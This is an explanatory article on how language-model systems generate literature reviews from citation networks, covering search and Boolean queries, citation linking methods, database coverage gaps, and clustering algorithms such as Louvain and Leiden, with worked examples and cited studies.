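# Literature reviews generated by language models from citation networks, and how experts judge them

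## What a generated literature review is

A literature review describes what earlier studies have found on a subject and how those studies relate to one another. Researchers read reviews to enter an unfamiliar field or to keep up with their own. In a generated literature review (or generated review), a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has written most of the text, with or without human editing. Some of the systems that produce these reviews start from a citation network, a graph whose points are papers and whose links come from the papers' reference lists. The model uses this network as a guide to the field when it writes the review.

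### Kinds of review

The word "review" covers several kinds of work with different standards. In a narrative review, an expert chooses which studies to discuss, without a fixed rule, and describes them. Computer scientists usually call their reviews surveys. A survey is meant to cover a whole technical area and sort its methods into groups. Even people trained in the field sometimes disagree about which papers count as reviews. For *SciReviewGen* (Kasanishi, Isonuma and colleagues, 2023), three annotators with computer-science backgrounds judged whether 889 papers with words such as "survey" or "overview" in their titles were literature reviews. They rejected 306 by majority vote. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

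A systematic review follows stricter rules. Reviewers state one clear question, such as whether fluoride in public water is safe, search for every study that bears on it, and combine the findings by a method that another team could repeat. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six steps: searching, screening the results, extracting data, assessing the quality of the evidence, analysing the data and writing. It cites an estimate that an average systematic review takes about 67 weeks. The paper is itself a scoping review, a related type that maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results. Of the 222 articles it kept from some 7,860 records, 137 dealt with software for screening titles and abstracts, so work on automating systematic reviews has focused mostly on selecting papers and much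 less on writing about them.

A bibliometric review treats publications as data. The reviewer counts papers and citations and maps which works cite which, and can do this without reading most of the papers. Such a map can reveal schools of thought that seldom cite one another, but it cannot show which school is right.

A review generated from a citation network uses bibliometric methods to map the literature and is meant to read like a survey paper. Some developers call the output a systematic review, but whether that label fits the system's own work depends on who searched for the papers. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for its system's texts, but in the main experiments the system received the reference list of an existing human review, so human authors had already done the finding and choosing that make a review systematic.

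A structured review organizes the field as well as describing it. It may use a hierarchy of topics and subtopics, a taxonomy that sorts methods into classes by stated differences, or a comparison table with a study in each row and a feature in each column. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyWeave*, point out that the same sub-areas fit into several valid taxonomies, and that a taxonomy doesn't order neighbouring classes, so a writer still has to decide which to discuss first. There is some evidence that researchers want this kind of help. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers in computer science, biology, English and political science, who preferred taxonomies, tables and other frameworks to narrative summaries. The sample was small and rather favourable to AI, since all eight already used generative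 AI for their writing. Even so, they did not trust a model to write a review unaided, and one said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

### Basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Repeating the prediction produces prose. There are limits on how many tokens a model can read at once and how many it can write in one response. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) noted in *AutoSurvey* that the leading models of the time could read more than 100,000 tokens but write about 8,000 at most, while a survey runs to tens of thousands. The early systems therefore wrote reviews in sections and joined them afterwards, and many later ones still do.

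A model that writes from memory alone may produce a fabricated reference, which is a reference to a work that does not exist. Searching a catalogue will reveal the error. A claim is unsupported if the cited source exists but does not support it, and someone has to read the source to find this out.

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means searching a collection of papers and giving the results to the model as evidence. A keyword search finds papers that share words with the question. Many systems instead compare embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts on similar topics get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for the question and one for each paper, then returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

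Precision and recall measure how well a search has worked. Precision is the share of the results that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant papers that the search found. If 200 papers are relevant to a question and a search returns 250 papers, 150 of them relevant, precision is 150 out of 250, or 60%, and recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Returning more papers tends to raise recall and lower precision.

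Wang and colleagues apply the same pair of ideas to the citations inside a finished review. Let *C* be the set of claims in the text, and let *h*(*c*, *R*) equal 1 if the references *R* attached to claim *c* together support it, and 0 if they do not. Then

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} h(c, R_c)$$

which is simply the share of claims with adequate support. Citation precision is the share of individual citations that do some work. A citation counts if the claim's references jointly support it and if, in addition, the paper supports the claim by itself or the other references would fail without it. A claim with one good reference and two irrelevant ones therefore gets full marks for recall and one third for precision. A language model decides the value of *h*. On this measure the longest AutoSurvey texts reached 82% recall and 77% precision, against 86% and 78% for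 surveys by human experts. Either human authors leave about one claim in seven without proper support or the automatic check makes a fair number of mistakes, and the scores alone do not settle which.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a city planner wants to know how much street trees cool a city and what the cooling depends on. The system turns the question into search queries and collects, say, 900 papers. The search may miss studies that use the term "canopy shade" and include studies of green roofs, because their vocabulary is nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues treat such off-topic papers as a main difficulty of the task. They give the example of a review of retrieval across text and images that fills up with papers about text alone.

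The system then uses the reference lists to link papers, for instance when one cites another or when two cite the same earlier works. Some papers have no links because the database has gaps, and a paper published last month has not had time to be cited. A community detection algorithm splits the network into clusters, which are groups of papers with many links to each other and few to papers in other groups. Here it might return one cluster on satellite temperature readings, one on simulated air flow in streets, one on how trees lose water and one on deaths in heat waves. Because clusters follow citing habits, one topic can end up in two clusters if meteorologists and foresters measure the same cooling but don't cite each other's papers.

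The language model makes an outline from the clusters. It can give a cluster a label that fits only half of its papers, or plan two sections that both explain evaporation. It then drafts each section from the papers in the matching cluster, and fabricated references and unsupported claims arise at this stage. For example, a draft may cite a study that measured 2 °C of cooling at noon in one street as evidence that trees cool cities by 2 °C. A draft can also cite every study correctly but report forty of them in a row without explaining why their results differ. Such a draft may have good coverage, meaning that it includes a large share of the relevant literature, but little insight, which is what a review adds by comparing, weighing and explaining its sources.

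In the last step, experts in the subject or a second language model grade the review. Graders can mistake polished writing for substance. Zhang and colleagues object that comparing the review with a single human survey rewards resemblance to that survey.

Errors made early in the pipeline do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues observe that when each step runs only once, errors in retrieval or organisation carry through to the final text. These errors are also the hardest to detect in the finished review. An expert who reads the planner's review can spot a wrong sentence, but will notice that the papers on canopy shade are missing only if they already know those papers.

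### From datasets to agents

The first systems and the models behind them are now outdated. In 2023, Kasanishi and colleagues released SciReviewGen, a dataset of 10,269 computer-science reviews and the 698,049 papers they cite. A model received the titles of a review and one of its chapters, plus the abstracts of the papers cited in that chapter, and had to write the chapter. It did not have to find or group the papers. Human evaluators judged about 30% of the generated chapters as good as the originals or better, while GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the day, produced almost no meaningful sentences. In 2024, AutoSurvey automated the whole process. It searched 530,000 computer-science papers from arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers before peer review, and retrieved 1,200 for each topic by embedding. A model drafted an outline from each batch of abstracts and merged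 the outlines into one. For each subsection, the system then retrieved 60 papers and wrote from the first 1,500 tokens of each. A survey took three minutes and cost $1.20. Go and colleagues later found no code for this retrieval-based drafting in the public release, so the program that other teams have tested may differ somewhat from the published method.

From 2025 on, developers turned to agents, language models that work in a loop, use tools and act on feedback. In LiRA, separate agents draft the outline, write the subsections and edit the whole, and a reviewing agent can send work back up to three times. Systems differ in which earlier steps feedback can change. *DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a system that extends its collection along citation links, clusters the papers and checks claims against the sources cited for them, but according to Zhang and colleagues its outline is final before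 the writing starts. Their own system, SurveyWeave, from November 2026, has separate agents for the papers, the outline and the text, and a problem found during writing can prompt changes to the papers and the outline. On 36 topics it scored 6 points above the best earlier specialised system and 8 above Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Codex therefore came within about two points of that earlier system, although it was not built for writing reviews. The same team designed SurveyWeave and the scoring scheme, which is a reason for caution about the size of its lead.

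### Why quality matters now

The growing literature creates demand for generated reviews, which add to that growth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Review articles were an early problem. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice arXiv published on 31 October, requires review articles and position papers in computer science to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. The news site The Decoder reported that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that moderators will probably reject papers without it. arXiv said its volunteer moderators were struggling to handle a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. The rule doesn't forbid generated reviews, but it moves the work of judging them from the moderators to journals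 and conferences.

arXiv has tightened other rules since. Gault (2026) lists the changes: in January 2026 new authors began to need an endorsement from an established one, in May arXiv announced one-year bans for careless use of AI, and in October it limited every author to two submissions a month. None of these loosens the rule on reviews. The ban bears on generated reviews directly, because fabricated references can trigger it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", and the magazine describes the measure as enforcement of standards that arXiv already had.

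A bad review can mislead AI agents as well as human readers. *DeepSurvey* presents surveys as a primary source of knowledge for AI agents that do research, and its developers tested a coding agent that had a single survey as its only literature. Such an agent can't check the survey for errors against another source. Yet according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, no widely adopted generator certifies that its references are free of fabrication and misattribution.

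## Collecting the papers and linking them by citation

The search step takes a research question or the abstract of a paper in progress and produces a list of records. Each record has a title and, if the database holds them, an abstract and a reference list. The linking step turns these records into the citation network and usually drops any paper that has no links to the others.

### Boolean queries

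Systematic reviewers normally search with a Boolean query, which joins terms with AND and OR. The searcher splits the question into concepts, lists alternative terms for each one, and asks for papers that contain at least one term from every list. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system of agents for systematic reviews, gives the general form:

$$Q = \bigwedge_{g \in G} \left( \bigvee_{t \in T_g} t \right)$$

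Here *G* is the set of required concepts, *T*<sub>g</sub> holds the alternative terms for concept *g*, the large ∧ means AND and the large ∨ means OR. The city planner asking about street trees could search for ("street tree" OR "urban tree" OR "canopy shade") AND (cooling OR temperature OR "heat stress"). An extra OR term can only add papers and an extra AND group can only remove them, so the searcher can work out why the query left out a given paper. Query syntax differs between databases, so ReviewPilot adapts it for PubMed, arXiv and OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research in all fields) and logs the exact query and the number of results for each.

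Boolean queries fail when the searcher does not know the vocabulary, and language models can help by suggesting synonyms. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) splits query writing into a series of prompts modelled on manual search design. The model breaks down the review's aim and extracts the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (a template common in medicine). It then turns these into concepts, expands the terms and assembles the query.

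Asking a language model to write the whole query in a single attempt works badly, at least with a small model. Achkar, Gollub and Potthast (2026), in *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science*, gathered 1,212 reviews along with the Boolean queries their authors used. They gave GPT-4.1 Mini each review's title and objective and had it write a query in one attempt. They then compared four kinds of search on a pool of about 104,000 works that the reviews cite, and measured how much of each review's reference list each one retrieved. BM25, one of the four, ranks papers by how often the query's words occur in them and gives rare words more weight.

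| Search method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' Boolean queries, simplified | 35% | 34% |
| Boolean queries by GPT-4.1 Mini | 30% | 10% |
| BM25, first 1,000 results | 4% | 51% |
| Embeddings, first 1,000 results | 6% | 70% |

The model's queries missed nine out of ten references. The experts' score is probably too low, because the simplified queries lost features that only certain databases offer, such as controlled subject terms. Reference lists also contain background and methods papers that a query on the topic wouldn't be expected to find. Precision is low in the last two rows mostly because of the set-up. A review in this collection has about 83 references, so the precision of a list of 1,000 papers can't be much higher than 8%.

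A stronger model that can revise its queries does far better. Clarke and Smucker (2026), in *Boolean queries are all you need?*, connected GPT-5.5 to a Boolean search engine and allowed it up to 100 calls per topic. Each call could run a new query, fetch the next result of an old one or open a document, and the model graded each document it saw from 0 to 3. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The agent scored 0.69, compared with 0.62 for an embedding search by the same group and 0.82 for a more expensive pipeline in which language models reordered the results. The documents were passages from the web, and the test collection was public when OpenAI trained the model, so Clarke and Smucker call the results exploratory. Still, GPT-4.1 Mini may have done poorly more because it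 had only one attempt than because it used Boolean queries.

Better ranking may also help more than better queries. *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* (2026) argues that model-written Boolean queries rescue some failed searches, but that poor ranking is a bigger problem in most library search systems.

### Whether a search repeats

A Boolean query rerun on an unchanged database returns the same papers, which matters for a review that others should be able to check. Search tools built on language models don't guarantee this. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that a model's output can vary slightly even when every randomness setting is at its minimum, and he attributes this to parallel computation and rounding errors.

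Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, measured the problem from a student's position. They used plain language to ask four widely available AI tools for papers, and separately had the tools write Boolean queries, which they ran in Scopus, a subscription database owned by the publisher Elsevier. They kept at most 20 results per run and compared them with the results of a librarian's search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They had verified the DOI (the permanent identifier) of every paper in the librarian's results.

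Over 16 runs, plain-language requests often returned fewer papers than requested, repeatedly gave faulty records and overlapped little with the librarian's results. With Boolean queries, more runs reached their target and more of the records could be traced, but repeated runs still returned different sets of papers. Leon and Kudelka note that the set can be unstable even when individual records are correct. The 16 runs covered four tools and two methods, or about two runs per combination, which is enough to show that results vary but not to measure by how much. The limit of 20 also reduced the overlap, since the final set after screening contained 37 studies.

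### Following references from seed papers

Searchers can also follow citations, which don't depend on shared vocabulary. They start from a few relevant papers, called seeds, and look through the works those papers cite or the later papers that cite them. A study that uses none of the planner's search terms may still cite the same early work on urban heat as the seeds do.

In *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, Rajit, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated this on 27 systematic reviews in health, environmental management and social policy. Their seeds were papers cited in each review's background or methods section, except those the review also included as evidence. They then collected the papers that the seeds cited and the papers that cited the seeds. This gave higher precision but lower recall than the reviews' original searches, and it worked better in environmental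 management than in social policy. The lower recall was almost inevitable, because they assumed that the original searches had found everything and set their recall at 100%. They also chose the best combination of seeds knowing which papers the reviews had included, which a reviewer who is still searching can't know. They recommend the method as a supplement to keyword search.

Following references for more than one step reaches many more papers. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026), a model writes ten varied queries, and the program sends them to arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. The results go into a queue at depth 0. The program takes the first paper from the queue, fetches its reference list, and adds every new paper to the pool and to the end of the queue, one level deeper. It goes no deeper than level 3, and stops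 earlier if the pool reaches a set size.

The test measured how many of the references in 250 computer-science papers from June 2025 the system could find. Keyword search alone never exceeded about 15% recall, even with 100,000 results. With reference-following, recall passed 80% within the first 10,000 papers, but the relevant papers were still hard to separate from the rest. Even with the best ranking, the first 100 papers contained only 22% of the references, and the first 1,000 contained 52%.

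The 80% may be somewhat too high. One of the ranking prompts includes an instruction to score any duplicate of the query paper 0, which suggests that the search sometimes returns the query paper itself. Its reference list would then contain the papers the system is meant to find. The method is also limited because reference lists contain only earlier work, so the newest papers have to come from the keyword search.

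Each extra step through the citations can take the collection further from its topic. *SotA Lens* (Cordeiro, 2026) began with about 200 search results on projecting images onto moving or irregular objects. Following their references one step back produced a graph of 2,198 papers and 8,249 citations. Cordeiro stopped there because another step would have made the collection many times larger and pulled in more generic background literature. The method also lists the papers for which it could not find proper records, so readers can see part of what is missing.

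### Re-ranking the results

Searches return far more results than a model can use, so most systems re-rank them and keep the top of the list. *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this step. A model wrote three keyword queries from the abstract of a new arXiv paper to find the works that the paper cites. The first 100 results contained less than 7% of these works. Adding an embedding search raised this to between 8% and 10%.

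The team then compared ways of reordering those results. When they asked GPT-4 to rank the candidates, about 40% of its lists were incomplete. In a second method, called debate ranking, a Llama 3.1 model wrote arguments for and against citing each candidate, supported by sentences copied from the candidate's abstract. A program checked that the sentences were in the abstract and prompted the model again if they were not. The model then estimated the probability that the new paper should cite the candidate. Debate ranking did better than GPT-4's lists, though its results got slightly but significantly worse without the quotation check. Sorting the papers by the similarity of their embeddings worked better than either method.

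Agarwal and colleagues reported that re-ranking doubled "normalized recall" compared with simple search. This measure counts only the references that the search had already found:

$$\text{normalised recall at } k = \frac{|\text{first } k \text{ results} \cap \text{true references}|}{|\text{all results} \cap \text{true references}|}$$

Suppose a paper cites 40 works, the search finds four of them, and three are in the first ten results. Normalised recall at 10 is 75%, while ordinary recall at 10 is 7.5%. Re-ranking can't recover the 36 cited works that the search missed.

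The models in that study are long out of date, but in the 2026 experiments by Sahu and colleagues, embeddings were again the best at ranking cited works near the top. Debate ranking gave a list with less repetition of the same sub-topic. A review has to cover a whole field, so this variety may be worth some loss of precision.

Both studies treat the reference list of a human-written paper as the correct answer, but Sahu and colleagues found reasons to doubt this. They had a language model rate the topical relevance of each cited work, and it rated 51% of the human references as moderately relevant or better, against 86% to 88% of the papers chosen by the best re-rankers. About 5% of the human references shared an author with the citing paper, compared with 2% for those re-rankers. However, many of the low-rated references were to standard algorithms or software, which authors have good reason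 to cite. The rating model and the re-rankers also used the same information, the candidates' titles and abstracts, so their tendency to agree isn't surprising.

### Three kinds of link

Once the system has its papers, it can link them in three ways. The simplest is direct citation. Let *c*<sub>ij</sub> equal 1 if paper *i* cites paper *j*, and 0 otherwise. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, ignore the direction of the citation and define the weight of the link as

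$$w^{\text{direct}}_{ij} = c_{ij} + c_{ji}$$

Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier works. If *R*<sub>i</sub> is the set of works that paper *i* cites, the weight is the number of shared references:

$$w^{\text{coupling}}_{ij} = |R_i \cap R_j|$$

Co-citation looks at later papers. If *S*<sub>i</sub> is the set of papers that cite paper *i*, the weight is the number of papers that cite both:

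$$w^{\text{co-citation}}_{ij} = |S_i \cap S_j|$$

For example, of three new papers, paper A might cite works 1 to 4, paper B works 3 to 5, and paper C works 5 and 6.

| Pair | Shared references | Coupling weight |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 5 | 1 |
| A and C | none | 0 |

Papers A, B and C don't cite each other, so they have no direct links, and no one has cited them yet, so they have no co-citation links either. Among the older works, 3 and 4 have a co-citation weight of 2 because A and B both cite the pair, and 5 and 6 have a weight of 1 because only C cites both.

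Raw counts tend to be higher for papers with long reference lists. A common correction is the Salton cosine, which divides the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. This gives 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58, for A and B, and 1/√(3 × 2), or about 0.41, for B and C. The second link is half as strong as the first by raw count but about 70% as strong after the correction, because C has a shorter list than A.

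A direct citation shows that one author thought another's work relevant, so a chain of citations can trace how an idea developed. Coupling links papers that cite the same sources. It works from the day of publication, which makes it the most useful link for recent research, but it misses papers that approach the same problem from separate traditions. It can also link papers that have only a statistical method in common. Co-citation links papers that later work cites together. It reflects how later researchers see the field and can change as their views change, but it can't link a new paper until others have cited it.

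Linking papers only by direct citation produces a sparse network. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) examined a sample of about four million papers and found that each cited 40 to 50 works, but only a small fraction of these were in the sample. The average paper had about nine direct links to others in the sample, and 17% of papers had none.

Surveys and other heavily connected papers cause the opposite problem. A survey that cites 200 papers creates a co-citation link between every pair of them, 19,900 links in all, although many of the pairs share only a broad subject. Coupling has the same problem with widely cited references. If 500 papers cite the same software package, that reference alone links 124,750 pairs.

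Indirect links can also help with the search. *Ranked (In)direct Citation Searching in Systematic Reviews* tested a method that collects works connected to the seeds by any of the three links and ranks them. In its case study, a reader had to screen 48 titles and abstracts for each one that looked relevant, compared with 57 for direct citation searching. Direct searching found both of the papers that made it into the review and the ranked method found one, but two papers are too few to show which method is better.

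### Combining the links

Yoo combined all three kinds of link to make a denser network, which the paper calls an augmented citation graph. The sample contained 500,000 papers from each of eight sciences, excluding reviews and surveys. Yoo drew the links from OpenAlex's full table of about 2.5 billion citations, so a work outside the sample could still connect two papers inside it.

A direct citation between two papers in the sample gets a weight of at least 1. Two papers get a coupling link if they share at least three references, weighted by the Salton cosine of their reference lists. They get a co-citation link if at least three papers cite both, weighted by the cosine of their sets of citing papers. If a pair has several kinds of link, Yoo adds the weights. For example, two papers with 45 references each that share nine would have a coupling weight of 9/45, or 0.2. If one also cites the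 other, the total rises to at least 1.2. A cosine is never more than 1, so a direct citation always counts at least as much as the strongest coupling link. The minimum of three shared references would remove every coupling link in the example of papers A, B and C. It is reasonable for lists of 45 references but too strict for very short ones.

Yoo uses two caps to limit the links created by papers that are cited by, or cite, very many others. For coupling, the cap applies to references that more than 500 papers in the sample cite, to remove what the paper calls universal-reference noise. For co-citation, it applies to papers that cite more than 200 works in the sample. Such papers behave like surveys, and the cap catches them however the database labels them. It would also catch a long, careful review of one narrow topic, even though that review's co-citations would be informative.

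The resulting network has 14.6 million direct links, 132.2 million coupling links and 21.2 million co-citation links. After merging multiple links between the same two papers, 153.2 million links remain between 3.58 million papers, about 85 per paper, and most come from coupling. With direct citations alone, community detection had produced either one huge cluster or fragments of two or three papers. Even with all three kinds of link, cleaning removed 10.5% of the sample, mostly papers with no links to the rest, and a system that writes only from such a network would never mention them.

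Yoo also tested whether citations improve search, using 80 queries on narrow research topics. BM25 put a paper from the right topic first for 39% of the queries, and the best embedding model did so for 51%. Reordering the BM25 results by how often the other results cited them raised BM25's figure to 60%. The comparison is biased towards citations because the topics were defined by clusters in the same citation graph. In computer science, the best embedding model did better than the citation method, at 52% to 42%.

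### Gaps in the data

All three formulas assume complete reference lists. If the database has no list for paper B in the example above, both coupling links disappear and the three papers look unrelated.

Such gaps are common in OpenAlex, which many systems use because it is free. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found no references for 64% of its 271 million works. That figure covers documents of every age and type, and coverage is better for recent research papers. For 16.8 million recent publications that OpenAlex shares with Scopus and Web of Science, OpenAlex held 586 million references, about a fifth fewer than either of the other two. Part of the difference probably arises because OpenAlex drops references to works outside its own catalogue, while Scopus and Web of Science keep them as secondary entries. Two papers that cite the same uncatalogued government report therefore share a reference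 in Scopus but not in OpenAlex. For one article that Borrego and Urbano checked, OpenAlex had five of the nine references and was missing three government documents and a book.

Coverage also varies by region. According to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), OpenAlex includes more African publications than Scopus or Web of Science but has weaker reference data for them. An African study can therefore appear in the search results but be at the edge of the citation network or outside it.

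Scopus has fuller reference data but requires a subscription. Reviewers used it more than any other database in the collection of Achkar and colleagues, in 649 of the 1,212 reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also used it to rerun the original queries behind 100 published reviews and rebuild their paper collections, and a team without access could not repeat that work. Semantic Scholar is free, and Rajit and colleagues found that it listed more references per seed paper than OpenAlex. The system of Sahu and colleagues queries both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and uses a language model to extract references from the paper's PDF where their lists are incomplete.

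That remedy requires the PDF, and many papers are behind paywalls. Some abstracts are missing too. OpenAlex has none for 40% of its works. It takes much of its data from Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and Borrego and Urbano cite a study which found that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society had deposited no abstracts in Crossref in 2023 and 2024. When an abstract is missing, an embedding search can use only the title, unless the developers collect abstracts from publishers' websites, as Yoo did. A tool's results may also depend on whether the user has logged in through a library.

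Many papers exist as both a preprint and a journal article, each with its own DOI. If some researchers cite the preprint and others the article, the database may record these as citations of different works, which splits the study's links between two records. *ReviewPilot* removes records with nearly identical titles and authors but keeps any with different DOIs, so both versions can remain. Yoo merged the two versions before building the graph.

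Databases can also contain citations that no author made. Crossref doesn't check what publishers submit, and Borrego and Urbano describe a study of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the registered references did not appear in the articles. The false references had spread to other databases that rely on Crossref, where a program building a citation network would count them as real links.

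## Grouping the papers into topics

A network of several hundred papers is too complex for a model to write from directly, so the system first splits it into clusters, each of which may later become a section of the review. Community detection uses only the links between papers, not their content, so a person or a language model then has to identify each cluster's topic.

### Modularity

Many algorithms look for the split with the highest modularity. This score compares the links inside the clusters with the number one would expect if the links ran at random and every paper kept the number of links it has. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

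$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here *L* is the number of links in the whole network, *l*<sub>s</sub> is the number inside cluster *s*, and *d*<sub>s</sub> is the sum of the link counts of the papers in the cluster, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster, and the second is the share expected by chance. For weighted links, such as coupling links, sums of weights replace the counts.

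Take six papers, A to F. Papers A, B and C all have links to one another, and so do D, E and F. A single link between C and D joins the two triangles, which makes seven links in all. Each triangle has three internal links, and its papers have 2, 2 and 3 links, or 7 together. The expected share is therefore (7/14)², or 1/4, and splitting the network into the two triangles gives

$$Q = 2 \times \left( \frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4} \right) \approx 0.36$$

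Splitting the six papers into the two triangles gives the highest score. Moving C into the cluster with D, E and F lowers the score to 0.12. Putting all six papers in one cluster gives 0, and leaving each paper on its own gives −0.17.

There are 203 ways to split six papers into clusters and 115,975 ways to split ten, so no program can try every split of a real network. A high modularity score doesn't prove that the clusters are real topics. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that even a random network can have a split with very high modularity by chance.

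### Louvain

The usual shortcut for grouping papers is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It alternates between moving single papers between clusters and merging whole clusters.

1. Put every paper in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the papers one at a time. For each, work out how much modularity would rise if the paper joined the cluster of one of its neighbours, and make the move with the largest gain. If no move helps, leave the paper where it is. Go round again until nothing moves.
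3. Turn each cluster into a single point. The links between two clusters become one link with their combined weight, and the links inside a cluster become a loop from the point to itself.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller network until modularity stops rising.

From the formula for *Q*, the gain when a lone paper *i* joins cluster *s* is

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,s}}{L} - \frac{k_i \, d_s}{2L^2}$$

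where *k*<sub>i</sub> is the paper's number of links and *k*<sub>i,s</sub> is how many of them go to the cluster. In the six-paper network, A gains 0.10 by joining B and 0.08 by joining C, because C has more links and a link to it is less surprising. So A joins B. Paper C then gains 0.16 by joining A and B, against 0.05 by joining D, and the first triangle is complete. D, E and F end up together in the same way. In the second round there are only two points left, and merging them would lower the score by 0.36, so the algorithm stops.

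Real networks seldom need many rounds. On a network of 34 members of a karate club, the first round left six clusters, the second left four, and the third changed nothing. Blondel and colleagues split a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. The method spread because of this speed. In *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, a retrospective fifteen years later, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) call it one of the most popular methods for the task.

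The clusters depend on the order in which the program visits the papers. In early trials the order had little effect on the modularity score, but two splits with nearly equal scores can still put the same paper in different clusters. A review that reports its clusters should therefore also report the random seed.

Blondel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the phone calls of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator, then checked the clusters against each customer's recorded language, which the algorithm had not used. In all but one of the 36 clusters with more than 10,000 people, more than 85% of members had the same language. Researchers who cluster papers rarely have such a good outside check.

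### Small topics that disappear

Maximising modularity can merge small clusters that are visibly distinct. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of a ring of 30 groups, each with five points that are all linked to one another, and with a single link from each group to the next. Keeping the 30 groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging them into 15 pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity would merge them.

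The cause is the *L* in the formula. As the network grows, the number of links expected between two small groups falls well below one, so a single link counts as strong evidence that they belong together. Two groups of equal size, with one link between them and one from each to the rest of the network, can merge when each has fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links. Cordeiro's network of research on projecting images onto objects has 2,693 links for 2010–2023, so the threshold is around 36. Two groups of eight papers could merge because of one link between them, even if every paper were linked to all the others in its own group.

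*Community detection in graphs* (2009), a long survey, adds that a few false links are enough to merge two small, unrelated groups. This matters for citation data because some registered references do not appear in the articles.

Louvain partly avoids the problem because it keeps the result of every round. On the ring of 30 groups, the first round finds the correct groups and the second merges them in pairs, so a program that saves only the final round loses the correct groups.

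### Leiden

Louvain can also produce clusters whose parts aren't connected to each other, a fault that went largely unnoticed for a decade. Suppose that a survey of urban heat is the only paper connecting a group of satellite studies with a group on how trees lose water, and that all of them are in one cluster. The survey then moves to a cluster on city planning, where it has more links. The two groups are no longer connected, but each paper in them still has most of its links inside the old cluster, so none of them moves. Louvain moves papers only one at a time, and once it has merged a cluster into a single node, it can't split it again. A language model that has to name this cluster must then give one name to two topics.

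Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, measured how often this happens in six large networks. After one full run of Louvain, up to 23% of the clusters in a network were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised the modularity. In a network of 9.8 million papers from Web of Science, more than 5% of clusters were in separate pieces. Running Louvain again from its own result raised the modularity but made the problem worse. In one network, 16% of clusters were in pieces after the second run.

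Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step between moving and merging:

1. Move single papers, as in Louvain. To save time, the program keeps a queue and returns to a paper only when one of its neighbours has changed cluster.
2. Refine each cluster. Inside it, every paper starts alone again and may join other papers of the same cluster, but only where both sides are well connected to the cluster. The program picks at random among the mergers that raise the score and favours the larger gains.
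3. Turn the refined groups into points. Groups from the same cluster begin the next round together, but they are now separate points and can part.
4. Repeat.

In the urban-heat example, the satellite studies and the tree studies would become two points at step 3, and either could leave.

Traag and colleagues prove that every cluster Leiden returns is connected, but not that it is well connected after a single run. In the first run, Leiden produced more badly connected clusters than Louvain, but from the second run on it produced fewer. The Web of Science network took more than 750 runs on average to settle, so a program that stops after one or two gets only part of the benefit. Modularity scores hardly reflect this difference in connectedness. The best score for that network was 0.795 with Leiden and 0.791 with Louvain.

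### How many clusters

Neither algorithm decides how fine the map should be. That depends on a resolution setting, usually written γ, which multiplies the second term of the modularity formula. A higher γ makes the expected share of links count for more, so clusters have to be denser to survive. The formula above has γ = 1. In the six-paper network, the best split changes as follows:

| Resolution γ | Clusters | Best split |
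|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | 1 | All six papers together |
| 0.29 to 2.33 | 2 | The two triangles |
| 2.33 to 3.5 | 4 | A with B, E with F, C alone, D alone |
| Above 3.5 | 6 | Every paper alone |

The triangles remain clusters over a wide range of values, which is some reason to think they are real groups. The four-cluster split is harder to defend, since it separates C and D from their groups only because each has one more link than the others.

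Traag and colleagues describe an alternative score, the Constant Potts Model, that has no blind spot for small clusters:

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_{s} \left[ l_s - \gamma \, \frac{n_s (n_s - 1)}{2} \right]$$

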